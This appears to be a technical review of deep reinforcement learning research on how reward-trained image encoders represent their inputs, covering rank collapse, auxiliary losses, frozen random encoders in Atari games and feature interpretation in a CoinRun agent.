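Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average, but among tanh networks a higher rank usually made no significant difference to performance. A likely explanation is that inactive ReLU units lower both rank and performance. If so, low rank in ReLU networks is a sign of inactive units rather than the cause of poor performance, and rank is a poor guide to performance in other networks.

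The timing of a fall in rank matters too. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of offline DQN. The rank first drops abruptly, sometimes to a single digit, without harming performance. It then rises as the agent learns more complex behaviour. In some runs it collapses again, often along with the score, as many ReLU units become inactive. This last phase appeared only with offline TD learning, and the right settings could prevent it.

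These findings conflict with the claim that a high rank is necessary, though the two studies are not directly comparable. Lyle and colleagues studied agents that collect their own data and used a measure that falls when features shrink, whereas Gulcehre and colleagues used recorded data and a measure that ignores overall scale. A low rank also need not reduce an agent's score, because in a game with six actions, a DQN head needs only six features to output the correct value of every action. If the rank falls almost to zero, however, the head can no longer distinguish states that require different actions. Even a representation that is sufficient for the current policy can make the next improvement hard to learn.

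Recent work has shifted the dispute from rank itself towards the causes of lost plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats each change in the targets as a new task and derives two causal mechanisms of plasticity loss. It also proposes a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, that can be added to existing algorithms. A competing explanation is that the damage comes from value estimates growing out of control. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) argues for this explanation in soft actor-critic (SAC) agents that make many updates per step.

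Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for both explanations. They trained SAC agents to control three simulated bodies while adding noise to the agents' observations or actions. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps, which restores plasticity, improved learning on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with the observation noise. But in the hardest noisy settings, unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure. On easier tasks, noise sometimes helped preserve plasticity. The agents received measurements of the body instead of images, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage would occur in a visual encoder.

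### What reward-trained encoders leave out

An encoder that hasn't collapsed may still represent little beyond what its policy needs. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) trained actor-critic agents on six Atari games using reward alone, then froze the features and trained new output layers on three other tasks. These layers had to predict whether the immediate reward was positive, negative or zero, find the frame in a sequence that the researchers had replaced with one from a nearby moment, and infer which actions the agent had taken between frames. The table gives each score as a percentage of what a network achieved when all its layers could train on the task.

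| Task | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
| Swapped frame | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Actions taken | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |

Most scores fell by more than 30%. In Qbert, the swapped frame could be identified from the frozen features at most 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Agents trained on reward can still score low on immediate reward because the value function predicts a sum of rewards over many steps, which an agent can estimate well without knowing exactly when each reward will arrive.

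The comparison is limited because training every layer is an advantage on any task, and Shelhamer and colleagues did not report how an untrained encoder would score. The results show that reward-trained features are poorly suited to these tasks, but they do not show that training on reward removed the information. There were clear exceptions, such as Pong on two of the tasks and the swapped frame in Breakout.

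In another experiment, Shelhamer and colleagues erased a trained agent's policy and value outputs but kept the rest of the network. The agent had to explore from scratch again, but it recovered its performance far faster than it had first learned. Reward had produced a representation good enough for the game, and learning that representation seems to have taken much of the original training time.

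Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, found a similar bottleneck when agents controlled simulated bodies. On a walking task, SAC scored 974 when given the body's positions and velocities, but only 33 when learning from images. On Cheetah Run, a running task, the scores were 836 and 366. They then froze the Cheetah Run agent's image encoder and fitted a linear probe to predict the body's 8 positions and 9 velocities from the encoder's output. They did the same for an agent that had also learned to reconstruct its images. The probe recovered the body's state well from the encoder trained with reconstruction, but much less well from the one trained without it.

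The reward-only agent ran badly, so its encoder may not have finished learning what the task required. The result therefore doesn't show that reward leads an encoder to ignore the body. A fairer test would compare encoders from agents that perform equally well.

### How auxiliary tasks fill the gap

An auxiliary task adds its own heads to the encoder and its own term to the loss:

L = L_RL + λ L_aux

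The constant λ sets its weight. If the auxiliary heads predict numbers and make errors e_m with weights w_m, the combined push on the representation is proportional to

δ w + λ Σ_m e_m w_m

Here δ w is the push from the value head, as before. The auxiliary heads therefore train directions that the value head doesn't use, on every frame, with or without a reward. But if these directions are irrelevant to the game, they use up some of the same limited capacity.

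Shelhamer and colleagues measured both effects by training encoders on 100,000 steps of random play before reinforcement learning. The table compares the final scores with those of agents that started from random weights.

| Pretraining task | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing images | 100% | 82% | 99% | 107% | 51% | 62% |
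| Immediate reward | 100% | 101% | 100% | 91% | 97% | 96% |
| Swapped frame | 99% | 105% | 101% | 102% | 61% | 37% |
| Actions taken | 100% | 97% | 101% | 100% | 96% | 102% |
| Last three combined | 101% | 111% | 102% | 105% | 99% | 110% |

The combination was the safest choice, and its main benefit was faster learning. It improved data efficiency 2.7-fold over the first 10 million updates and 1.3-fold over all 60 million, by a measure based on the area under the learning curve. The advantage faded as the agents' play became less like the random play used in pretraining. In Pong, training on the auxiliary tasks alongside reward worked better than pretraining, because the auxiliary data then changed with the policy.

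Reconstruction requires the representation to contain enough information to redraw the image. This helps when the important objects are large and the background is simple, but a small ball contributes little to the error and a detailed background contributes a lot. Reconstruction can also destabilise training. Yarats and colleagues trained SAC with a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the representation, and the agent did worse than one whose encoder learned from reconstruction alone. They traced the problem to the noise and to the actor's gradients, which changed the encoder that the critic was using. They fixed this by removing the noise and letting only the critic and the reconstruction loss train the convolutional layers. The resulting agent, SAC+AE, matched the best methods that learn a model of the environment.

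SAC+AE also worked with coloured balls bouncing around the background, while two methods that predict future images did much worse. In Freed and colleagues' later tests with video backgrounds, reconstruction was a clear disadvantage. A few balls are much easier to reconstruct than a changing video, so they may leave the autoencoder enough capacity to represent the agent's body.

**Contrast** trains the encoder to match two versions of the same image, or two nearby frames, and to tell them apart from other images. CURL, a widely used method, makes the second version by altering the image at random. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would fail this task, so contrast directly discourages collapse. But it also rewards encoding any detail that makes matching easy, such as the clock in Boxing. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments, adding CURL's loss did not clearly increase rank.

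**Predicting future features** avoids reconstructing the image. The network predicts its own representation a few steps ahead, so it can leave out details that are hard to predict. But the representation can also collapse to a constant, which is perfectly predictable. Earlier work that Tang and Munos's analysis builds on showed that a predictor that adapts much faster than the encoder can prevent this collapse. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) lists CURL and SPR, which predicts future features, among the methods that reduce collapse and the number of inactive units.

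Random rewards address the cause of collapse that the theory identifies. The researchers generate many artificial reward functions, usually from networks with random weights, and train a separate value head to predict the returns from each. The heads' targets are different and nonzero even when the game gives no reward, so the features can't all shrink to zero. To predict these returns, the features have to represent which states lead to which.

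In experiments by Lyle and Rowland, random rewards helped Double DQN in games with rare rewards, and the agent did especially well in Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in some games with frequent rewards, although its training was unstable in Seaquest. Lyle and colleagues later found that random rewards can slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards, presumably because the artificial targets interfere with the real one. Across 15 Atari games, Tang and Munos found only a marginal gain over a DQN agent with a well-chosen learning rate.

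## How much of the representation is due to the reward?

A reward-trained encoder may represent some property of an image because of its architecture or the images it was trained on, rather than because of the reward. Convolutional filters pass on much of the image even with random weights, and a network can learn only from the images it sees. Researchers have tried to isolate the reward's contribution by training the same network with other objectives, changing the reward within one setting, and leaving the encoder untrained. In these experiments, the architecture and the images account for a good deal of the representation, and Pong agents with untrained filters can come close to the maximum score.

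### One rodent, eight objectives

Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*, started from an agent that controls a simulated rodent's body. The agent receives 64-by-64-pixel images from the rodent's viewpoint. It earns rewards in four tasks: climbing out of an uneven valley, jumping over gaps, tapping an orb twice with a set interval between taps, and finding orbs in a maze.

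Lindsay and colleagues trained networks with the same design as the agent's encoder on seven other objectives, using images recorded while the agent explored. They showed 2,048 test images, a quarter from each task, to all the networks and to untrained copies, and recorded the activity of four layers. The last column below gives the number of directions that account for 85% of the variance in the final layer's activity.

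| Network | What it learned to do | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward label | Predict the reward that follows an image | 1.3 |
| Task label | Name the task | 4.3 |
| Orientation label | Predict the rodent's orientation | 3.7 |
| All labels | Do all three | 7 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the image | 10.7 |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruct the image from a noisy code | 8 |
| Contrast | Tell whether two images are consecutive | 5.3 |
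| Reinforcement learning | Earn reward in the four tasks | 22 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between images in each network's representation, showed that the objective mattered more in later layers. Correlations between networks were often close to 1 in the first recorded layer and often near 0 in the last. The reward-trained network was on average the least similar to the others, particularly in the first three layers. Its closest matches were mostly the networks that had learned to name the task.

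The untrained networks were also fairly similar to the trained ones. This similarity faded by the last layer for many networks, but remained noticeable for the autoencoders and the orientation network. Lindsay and colleagues conclude that the architecture alone strongly influences how a network represents these images. The choice of images probably contributes too, because mazes and valleys look so different that a linear classifier could identify the task well from an untrained network's output.

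The reward-trained network also had the most selective units. For a unit with responses r_i to n images, the study measured selectivity as

s = (1 − (Σr_i)² / (n Σr_i²)) / (1 − 1/n)

A unit that responds equally to every image scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one image scores 1. With four images, a unit that responds equally to two and not to the others scores 0.67. Units in the last two layers of the reward-trained network scored higher than those in the other networks, so each responded to fewer images.

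The final layer of the untrained networks also had a high dimensionality, from which Lindsay and colleagues infer that training on labels, reconstruction or contrast had reduced it. Reward may therefore have preserved more of the initial variety rather than created the 22 directions. The result is very different from the collapse seen in Montezuma's Revenge, but the rodent agent had 38 movement outputs and four tasks, two of which gave frequent rewards, so its encoder could receive a training signal in many more directions.

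Lindsay and colleagues trained new networks to copy the agent's actions, to test whether its representation, which has many directions, specifies the 38 movements. A network given only the images did very badly. When also given the body's position, the network learned to switch off its visual part, and it still predicted about 40% of the variance in the actions. But the agent needs vision to identify its task and perform well, so Lindsay and colleagues think it uses vision to recognise goals and guide behaviour over longer periods, with the help of its memory. In the labyrinth, PPO's encoder did group images by the next move, but that move was a direction on a map rather than a set of joint commands.

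The study's main weakness is that it had only one reward-trained network, compared with three copies of each of the others. Copies trained with the same objective closely resembled one another, but this may not hold for reinforcement learning. The reward-trained network also came from an earlier project, where it had been trained as part of a larger agent that had memory and received information about its own body. Its differences from the other networks could come from that agent or its training procedure as well as from the reward.

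### A match with mouse cortex

Lindsay and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas of the mouse brain. They showed the networks the same natural photographs the mice had seen and compared the two sets of responses using RSA. They divided each score by the similarity between two halves of the mouse data, which corrects for noise in the recordings.

The networks trained with reinforcement learning, contrastive learning or reward prediction gave the best matches overall. The second recorded layer of the reinforcement learning network had the highest average match in all five areas. However, some individual contrastive networks matched particular areas better, and again there was only one reinforcement learning network in the comparison.

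The result shows that a reward-trained encoder can match mouse cortex at least as well as the best alternatives tested. The match may not depend on learning to act, because the network that only predicted rewards also did well. There was a trend for successive layers to correspond to successive brain areas, but the same layer gave the best match in every area.

### Cutting the reward off from the encoder

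RSA can show that reward changes an encoder, but not whether the change helps the agent. In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this by blocking the reward's gradient from the encoder. The policy still learned from reward, but the encoder learned only from a matching task. Given a randomly shifted image, it had to pick out the image from a few steps later among hundreds of others.

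In six tasks with simulated bodies, these agents did about as well as agents trained end to end, or better. They also did about as well in two kinds of three-dimensional maze game and in five of eight Atari games, but clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. In one maze game, the agent had to tag opponents with a laser, and it often saw them but rarely hit one. The agent trained on reward alone therefore stayed at an average score of zero. These agents' encoder could learn from every sighting and did not have this problem.

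Reward still affected some of these encoders indirectly. In a maze where the agent had to find a goal object, the method at first did slightly worse than end-to-end training, but did better once Stooke and colleagues trained the encoder more often on images from around the time of a reward. In all the games, the reward also shaped the policy, which determined what the agent saw. The experiments therefore show that the encoder often doesn't need the reward's gradient, but they don't show that it would learn equally well from any images.

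Stooke and colleagues mapped where each encoder's activity was strongest in one scene from Breakout. The untrained encoder responded mostly to the bricks, while the reward-trained encoder and the best contrastive encoder responded most strongly near the ball. A contrastive encoder that led to poor play focused on the paddle. In other examples, reward-trained encoders also responded to the score display, which the contrastive encoders ignored. These are individual scenes, and the maps have the same limits as other heatmaps, but they suggest that an encoder can learn to respond to the ball without reward, and that training with reward doesn't always filter out irrelevant parts of the screen.

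### New targets in the same apartment

In *Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2020) kept the training method and surroundings fixed and changed what the agent had to find. Their agents moved through detailed digital copies of real apartments and offices. Each agent received a camera image and a code for a target object, such as the fridge. It earned reward for getting closer to the target and for stopping where it had a good view of it.

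The researchers divided the target objects at random into two sets, A and B, and trained several PPO agents on each. They compared the encoders with PWCCA, which finds the combinations of features that correlate best across two networks. Agents trained on the same set still differ because they start from different random weights, so their differences are the baseline for judging whether agents trained on different sets differ more.

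An A encoder and a B encoder were about as far apart as two A encoders. Wijmans and colleagues found the same in four other environments and with a second network design. The result also held in a different task, in which agents had to reach given coordinates and the two groups trained in apartments with different furniture layouts. A new policy could also learn B from an encoder trained on A, without further changes to the encoder.

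The agent's structure may explain part of this result. The target code joined the network only after the encoder had processed the image, so the encoder had to produce a vector that would work for every target in its set. Finding a fridge and finding a sofa both require the agent to detect walls, doorways and open floor, and much of the reward came from moving closer to the target. As Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge, the two tasks were quite similar.

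### Hide and seek

A study of a different game found large differences between encoders. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Hide and Seek*, trained PPO agents to hide from a programmed seeker in a small arena with obstacles. The hider saw the arena from its own viewpoint, earned 0.001 for each step it survived, and lost 1 when the seeker caught it.

The researchers changed one or two conditions at a time. Some hiders were faster or slower, and some faced a less predictable seeker or maps with randomly placed obstacles. Two variants added a visibility reward, which gave the hider an extra 0.001 on each step when the seeker couldn't see it and took away 0.001 when the seeker could.

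After training, Chen and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict whether the seeker was in view in each image and whether the seeker could see the hider. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with the accuracy for an untrained network in brackets. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

| Variant | Seeker in view | Hider visible to seeker | Mean steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 91% (77%) | 75% (64%) | 500 |
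| Faster hider | 90% (73%) | 78% (60%) | 526 |
| Slower hider | 84% (78%) | 81% (69%) | 73 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 96% (78%) | 95% (65%) | 277 |
| Unpredictable seeker, random maps | 96% (79%) | 95% (71%) | 291 |
| Visibility reward | 96% (78%) | 95% (66%) | 236 |
| Visibility reward, faster hider | 78% (72%) | 63% (60%) | 406 |

Only two pairs of variants isolate the effect of the reward, and they show opposite effects. Adding the visibility reward to the basic game raised the accuracy of the second probe from 75% to 95%. Adding it to the game with a faster hider lowered the accuracy from 78% to 63%, barely above the untrained network. Making the seeker unpredictable also raised the accuracy in the basic game to 95%, without any change to the reward. The agent's experience could therefore affect the representation as much as the reward does.

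Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the hider's weaknesses. A fast hider can wait until the seeker comes close and then run, but a hider at a moderate disadvantage must track what the seeker can see. If the disadvantage is too great, learning fails, as it largely did for the slower hider. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a curve fitted to seven policies, one for each variant. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of each difference came from random starting weights.

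### Why the two studies disagree

The navigation study changed only the target objects, and an agent could use much the same knowledge of the apartment to find the sofa or the fridge. The visibility reward, however, depended directly on something the probe later tested. To get that reward, the hider had to respond to where the seeker was looking.

A probe can also detect differences that an average correlation misses. For example, two encoders with 256 features each might correlate perfectly in 255 matched directions and not at all in the last. Their average correlation would be 0.996, so they would look almost identical. But if the last direction represents whether the seeker can see the hider, a probe would find a large difference. PWCCA weights the directions unequally, so the exact figure would vary, but it could still miss a property that takes up little of the representation.

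The evidence for "no difference" is better controlled, because Wijmans and colleagues compared each change with the effect of a new random seed. Chen and colleagues did not, and their agents' behaviour changed along with the reward. For example, the fast hider with the visibility reward tended to watch the seeker from behind, so it saw different images from the other hiders. A study combining the two approaches would use probes for the properties each reward depends on, a common set of test images, and several runs of every variant.

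### Agents with random filters

The simplest way to find out what visual learning contributes is to train an agent without it. In the study whose ablations appeared earlier, Norton froze the standard Atari encoder at its random starting weights. The encoder turned each input into 3,136 numbers, and only the layers after it could learn, much as in early agents with hand-designed features.

The main comparison used six Pong agents trained with the same procedure. As training progressed, the game began to repeat an agent's previous action at random, up to a quarter of the time, so that agents couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of moves. Pong scores range from −21 to +21.

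| Encoder | Score | Active units in the next layer, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | +14.1 | 5 |
| Frozen | +18.4 | 7 |
| Frozen | +18.7 | 11 |
| Trained | +14.4 | 64 |
| Trained | +20.5 | 64 |
| Trained | +20.6 | 64 |

Two of the frozen encoders came within about two points of the best trained ones. Ablating the active units reduced all six scores to −21, while setting only the inactive ones to zero made almost no difference. Norton also removed a single unit from another agent, which played Pong with just three active units. This unit carried almost no information about which action to take, but it tracked the estimated value. Removing it lowered the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4.

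These scores come from the more successful runs. Only 3 of about 20 frozen encoders passed an early screening test under this procedure, and only 2 of 14 trained encoders reached expert level. Agents with frozen encoders also learned much more slowly. In a version of Pong without random repeats, five of them needed between 45 and 125 million steps to reach an average score of zero, while agents with trained encoders needed fewer than 5 million.

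Results in the other games were more mixed:

- **Breakout.** Without random repeats, three frozen agents scored 221, 303 and 351 after 400 to 853 million steps, compared with 388 for a trained agent. With random repeats, three frozen agents that had trained for them scored only 49 to 63, compared with 298.
- **Space Invaders.** Two frozen agents each ended with 42 active units, many more than in Pong.
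- **Freeway.** Frozen agents scored 21 to 23, about what an agent earns by pressing "up" all the time. One of them had no active units at all. Some trained agents fell into the same habit, but the best scored almost 34.

An agent can earn that score on Freeway without seeing anything, so the score is not evidence that random filters are enough. The Breakout agents did use their filters, but may have depended on the game being predictable. When Norton added random repeats to the game, the agent that had scored 351 scored only 26.

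### Why learning was slow

Norton first took the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity. Pong needs little information, the argument went, so its agents use few units. A follow-up, Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdraws this conclusion. The number depends strongly on how far the encoder's outputs lie from zero compared with how much they vary:

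offset = ‖average of φ(x)‖ / √(sum of the variances of the features)

Suppose an encoder has two features with averages of 3 and 4 and variances of 0.5 each. The average vector has length 5 and the variances sum to 1, so the offset is 5 and the images form a small cluster far from zero. A ReLU unit in the next layer is active only on one side of a dividing line. The line usually misses such a cluster, so the unit is active for either all of the images or none of them. A unit that starts out inactive for every image gets no gradient, so it stays inactive.

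In Pong, most of the screen is bright and never changes, and a random encoder roughly preserves the offset of its input. The median offset was 27.5 in Pong, 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. To reduce the offset, Norton subtracted the game's average screen from every input. The table compares six networks under each condition, all trained without random repeats for 50 million steps. The Breakout scores are averaged over all of training.

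| Encoder and input | Pong: million steps to reach a score of 18 | Pong: active units | Breakout: average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original screens | Not reached | 3–6 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average screen subtracted | 3.3–4.6 | 59–63 | 21–24 |
| Trained, original screens | 2.8–4.6 | 63–64 | 219–241 |
| Trained, average screen subtracted | 1.7–2.3 | 64 | 226–254 |

An agent with random filters learned Pong about as fast as an ordinary agent when one fixed image was subtracted from the screens. The frozen encoders captured the necessary information even without the subtraction, since linear probes could read the positions of the ball and both paddles from them with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect prediction. This agrees with the earlier probing study by Anand and colleagues, in which untrained encoders often did better than reward-trained ones.

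Trained encoders reduced the offset by themselves, from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4 in Pong. Reward may therefore have trained these encoders partly to remove the constant background, so that the next layer could learn. Norton did not test whether this was why they learned faster, and subtracting the average screen also made the inputs smaller, which may have helped. Trained encoders still had an advantage when both kinds of encoder received the altered screens, although that comparison used single runs.

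In Breakout, subtracting the average screen kept more units active but left the gap almost unchanged. Norton doesn't know why. A fair amount of offset remained, which may still have put the frozen encoders at a disadvantage. Alternatively, random filters may represent something in the game, such as the ball among a changing pattern of bricks, too poorly for the later layers to use quickly.

### Trained encoders settle early

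If the encoder has a limited amount to learn, it might finish long before the policy does. Chen, Lee and colleagues found signs of this in two Atari games and a task with a simulated body (*Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, 2021). They mapped where the encoder responded most strongly, and these maps changed a lot in the first 20% of training but little after that.

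In a walking task, they also used SVCCA, a close relative of PWCCA, to compare each layer with itself 10,000 steps later. The convolutional layers soon became very similar across this interval, while higher layers of the policy and value networks continued to change. A high score over such a short interval shows only that change is slow, and small changes can still add up over a long run.

A more direct test is to freeze the encoder partway through training. Across eight Atari games and several simulated bodies, agents whose encoders were frozen early reached about the same final performance as agents whose encoders kept learning. Freezing also worked with a much deeper encoder of 15 convolutional layers. The researchers reported results only for the best freezing time they tried, so the experiments show that a suitable time exists, but not that every early time works. The Atari agents used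 Rainbow without an added loss, but the agents with simulated bodies also used CURL's contrastive loss, so reward was not the only signal shaping their encoders.

Norton's trained encoders changed quickly too. In Pong and Breakout, the offset fell below 2 within the first 1.5 million of 50 million steps. In Breakout it later rose again, so that encoder had not completely settled.

The filters settle early in training, which limits how reward can shape them. At that stage the agent plays badly, receives few rewards, and hasn't seen the situations that only skilled play reaches. If the filters barely change afterward, most later improvement must come from how the higher layers use them. This makes it more likely that the filters learn general visual features, such as edges and small moving objects, than a detailed strategy. The filters in these agents do still need some training. Chen, Lee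 and colleagues note that freezing the encoder at its random starting weights is ineffective, citing Stooke and colleagues, whose frozen random encoders did much worse on Atari than trained ones. Norton's results on unaltered screens are consistent with this, at least for training runs of ordinary length.

### How much must an agent learn to see?

In Pong, very little of the representation is due to the reward. A trained agent scored +20.5, and the three frozen agents achieved between 85% and 96% of its improvement over the worst possible score of −21. This shows that the convolutional filters need almost no training for an agent to play Pong well, given enough time or a simple correction to the input. The percentages don't measure how much of the visual representation was innate, because the layer after the encoder still learned to pick out the useful responses.

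Assuming random play scores about 2 points, the same calculation for Breakout gives 57% to 90% without random repeats but 16% to 21% with them. After 50 million steps, the frozen encoders' average score was about a tenth of the trained encoders'. The share that an agent must learn therefore varies, even within one game, with how predictable the game is and how long the agent can train.

Pong is an unusually favourable case for random filters because the ball and paddles are almost the only things that move. Norton found that about 6% of its pixel values vary from one screen to the next, compared with 17% in Breakout and 32% in Space Invaders. Random filters preserve differences between images whether or not they matter, so they work best when most of the differences matter. *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features* (2023) makes a similar point about robot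 control, where random features follow changes in the image and not in the reward, and an important change may affect only a few pixels. In a first-person world, turning the camera changes almost every pixel, while a door opening in the distance changes very few. An object also looks different from every angle, and random filters have no built-in way to treat those views as alike.

Some evidence suggests that random filters can also work in richer scenes. In one study, agents with random convolutional features did about as well on two simulated robot-arm tasks as Dreamer, a strong method that learns a model of its environment. Wijmans and colleagues, who used realistic apartments, had to keep the policy small, with about 80% of the agent's parameters in the encoder, because a larger policy could manage with a frozen random encoder. They mention this only in passing, but it suggests that large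 enough later layers can make up for an untrained encoder. A fair test would give agents with frozen random encoders and agents with trained encoders the same large policy network, then train them all in a first-person world for hundreds of millions of steps.

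## Do agents learn to recognise the objects in their world?

Agents trained only on reward can develop features that respond to particular objects, such as coins, enemies and obstacles. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2020 study of one agent playing CoinRun, a platform game. The researchers found features for several kinds of object and showed that removing the feature for an object made the agent collide with it. They proposed that such features form when the training levels are varied enough. Later work suggests that these features can depend on an object's surroundings, and that an agent may rely on a wall or an on-screen gauge instead of the object that brings the reward.

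### The CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. It has to avoid lava, stationary buzzsaws and enemies that move left and right. The game generates each level at random, so memorising a few routes isn't enough. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner of the screen show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

The researchers trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The agent had no memory and received a single 64 by 64 pixel image as input. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time left. The actor and critic shared five convolutional layers. The researchers concentrated on the third because they found features in the others much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels,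 each of which holds one filter's response at every position in the image.

### From activations to objects

A strong response in a channel doesn't mean that the response matters to the agent. The researchers therefore used *attribution*, which divides the value estimate among the activations that produced it. Let a be the third layer's activations for one image, and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The share of activation i is

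a_i ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂a_i dα

The integral is the average gradient as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to F(a) − F(0), the value estimate minus the network's output when all the layer's activations are zero.

To see why averaging is necessary, suppose the value rises one for one with a coin activation until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient there is zero, so multiplying it by the activation would give the coin no credit. But the average gradient along the path is 0.5, because the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives the coin credit for the full value of 1.

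This produces a separate number for every channel at every position. To summarise them, the researchers used *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). They sampled a few thousand frames and made a table M with one row per position per frame and one column per channel. NMF approximates this table as

M ≈ H D

where neither H nor D contains negative numbers. Each row of D is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and H gives the amount of each direction at each position. For example, with three channels:

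| Row of M | Amount of direction (2, 0, 1) | Amount of direction (0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Directions can add to one another but not cancel, so each tends to correspond to a separate part of the data. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They also tried factoring the activations, but factoring the attributions usually picked out more important features when there were only a few directions.

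Each direction's label describes the image patches where it was strongest. With four directions, the labels were "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". Factoring the activations into 16 directions also gave detectors for walls, steps, the edges of boxes and the ends of platforms. Most directions were close to a single channel, so the network had nearly one channel per kind of object.

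Some of these detectors responded to more than one object. The coin direction, for example, also responded strongly to the speed square in the corner when the agent was moving right at full speed. This probably causes little confusion, because coins never appear in the left half of the agent's view, so later layers can distinguish the two by position.

The same tools helped explain some of the agent's errors. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, although no coin was in view. The coin feature had responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. At another point the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network had treated the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw. The researchers called these errors hallucinations. Both were too brief to affect the agent's actions.

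### Blinding the agent to one object

To test the labels, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen direction v. They multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the directions were close to single channels, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

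| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended object, and each serves as a control for the other. Removing the buzzsaw direction didn't make the agent worse at avoiding enemies, so the extra collisions with buzzsaws can't come from general damage to the network. Blinding the agent to left-moving enemies also increased its collisions with right-moving ones. Enemies can change direction, so some of these collisions may be with enemies that the agent failed to detect before they turned round.

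The edits also show that the policy uses these features. The researchers had found them through the value estimate, which doesn't choose actions, but removing the features changed how the agent moved.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced about 39% of the increase in failures that complete blindness would cause. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% before it began to harm other abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

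### The diversity hypothesis

CoinRun's levels vary in layout but all use the same small set of objects. The researchers could interpret the features in the third layer, which detect where those objects are. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular colour combinations, and later ones responded to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. The researchers therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level.

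The argument for "only if" is that an agent with little variety in its training can succeed by memorising, without learning features that work in new situations. The "if" is looser, because an agent gains nothing by representing an object that doesn't matter for the task, however much that object varies.

The researchers trained two agents on each of several fixed sets of levels. Two of the researchers then independently scored eight features from each agent on whether the feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

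| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable (range) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

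Agents' performance on new levels and the share of their features that were interpretable both rose with the number of training levels, but not at the same rate. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, agents became better at new levels while their features became no easier to interpret. The share of interpretable features more than doubled between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, although the agents already completed 90% of new levels. Agents can therefore generalise to some extent without features that people can recognise.

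The scores are also uncertain. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge gave a score of 53% and the other gave 9%. The judges didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly the value estimate rose. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They marked features down for relying on background objects. Relying on those objects also makes an agent fail on new levels, so the scoring rule may account for part of the link with generalisation. The researchers described the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

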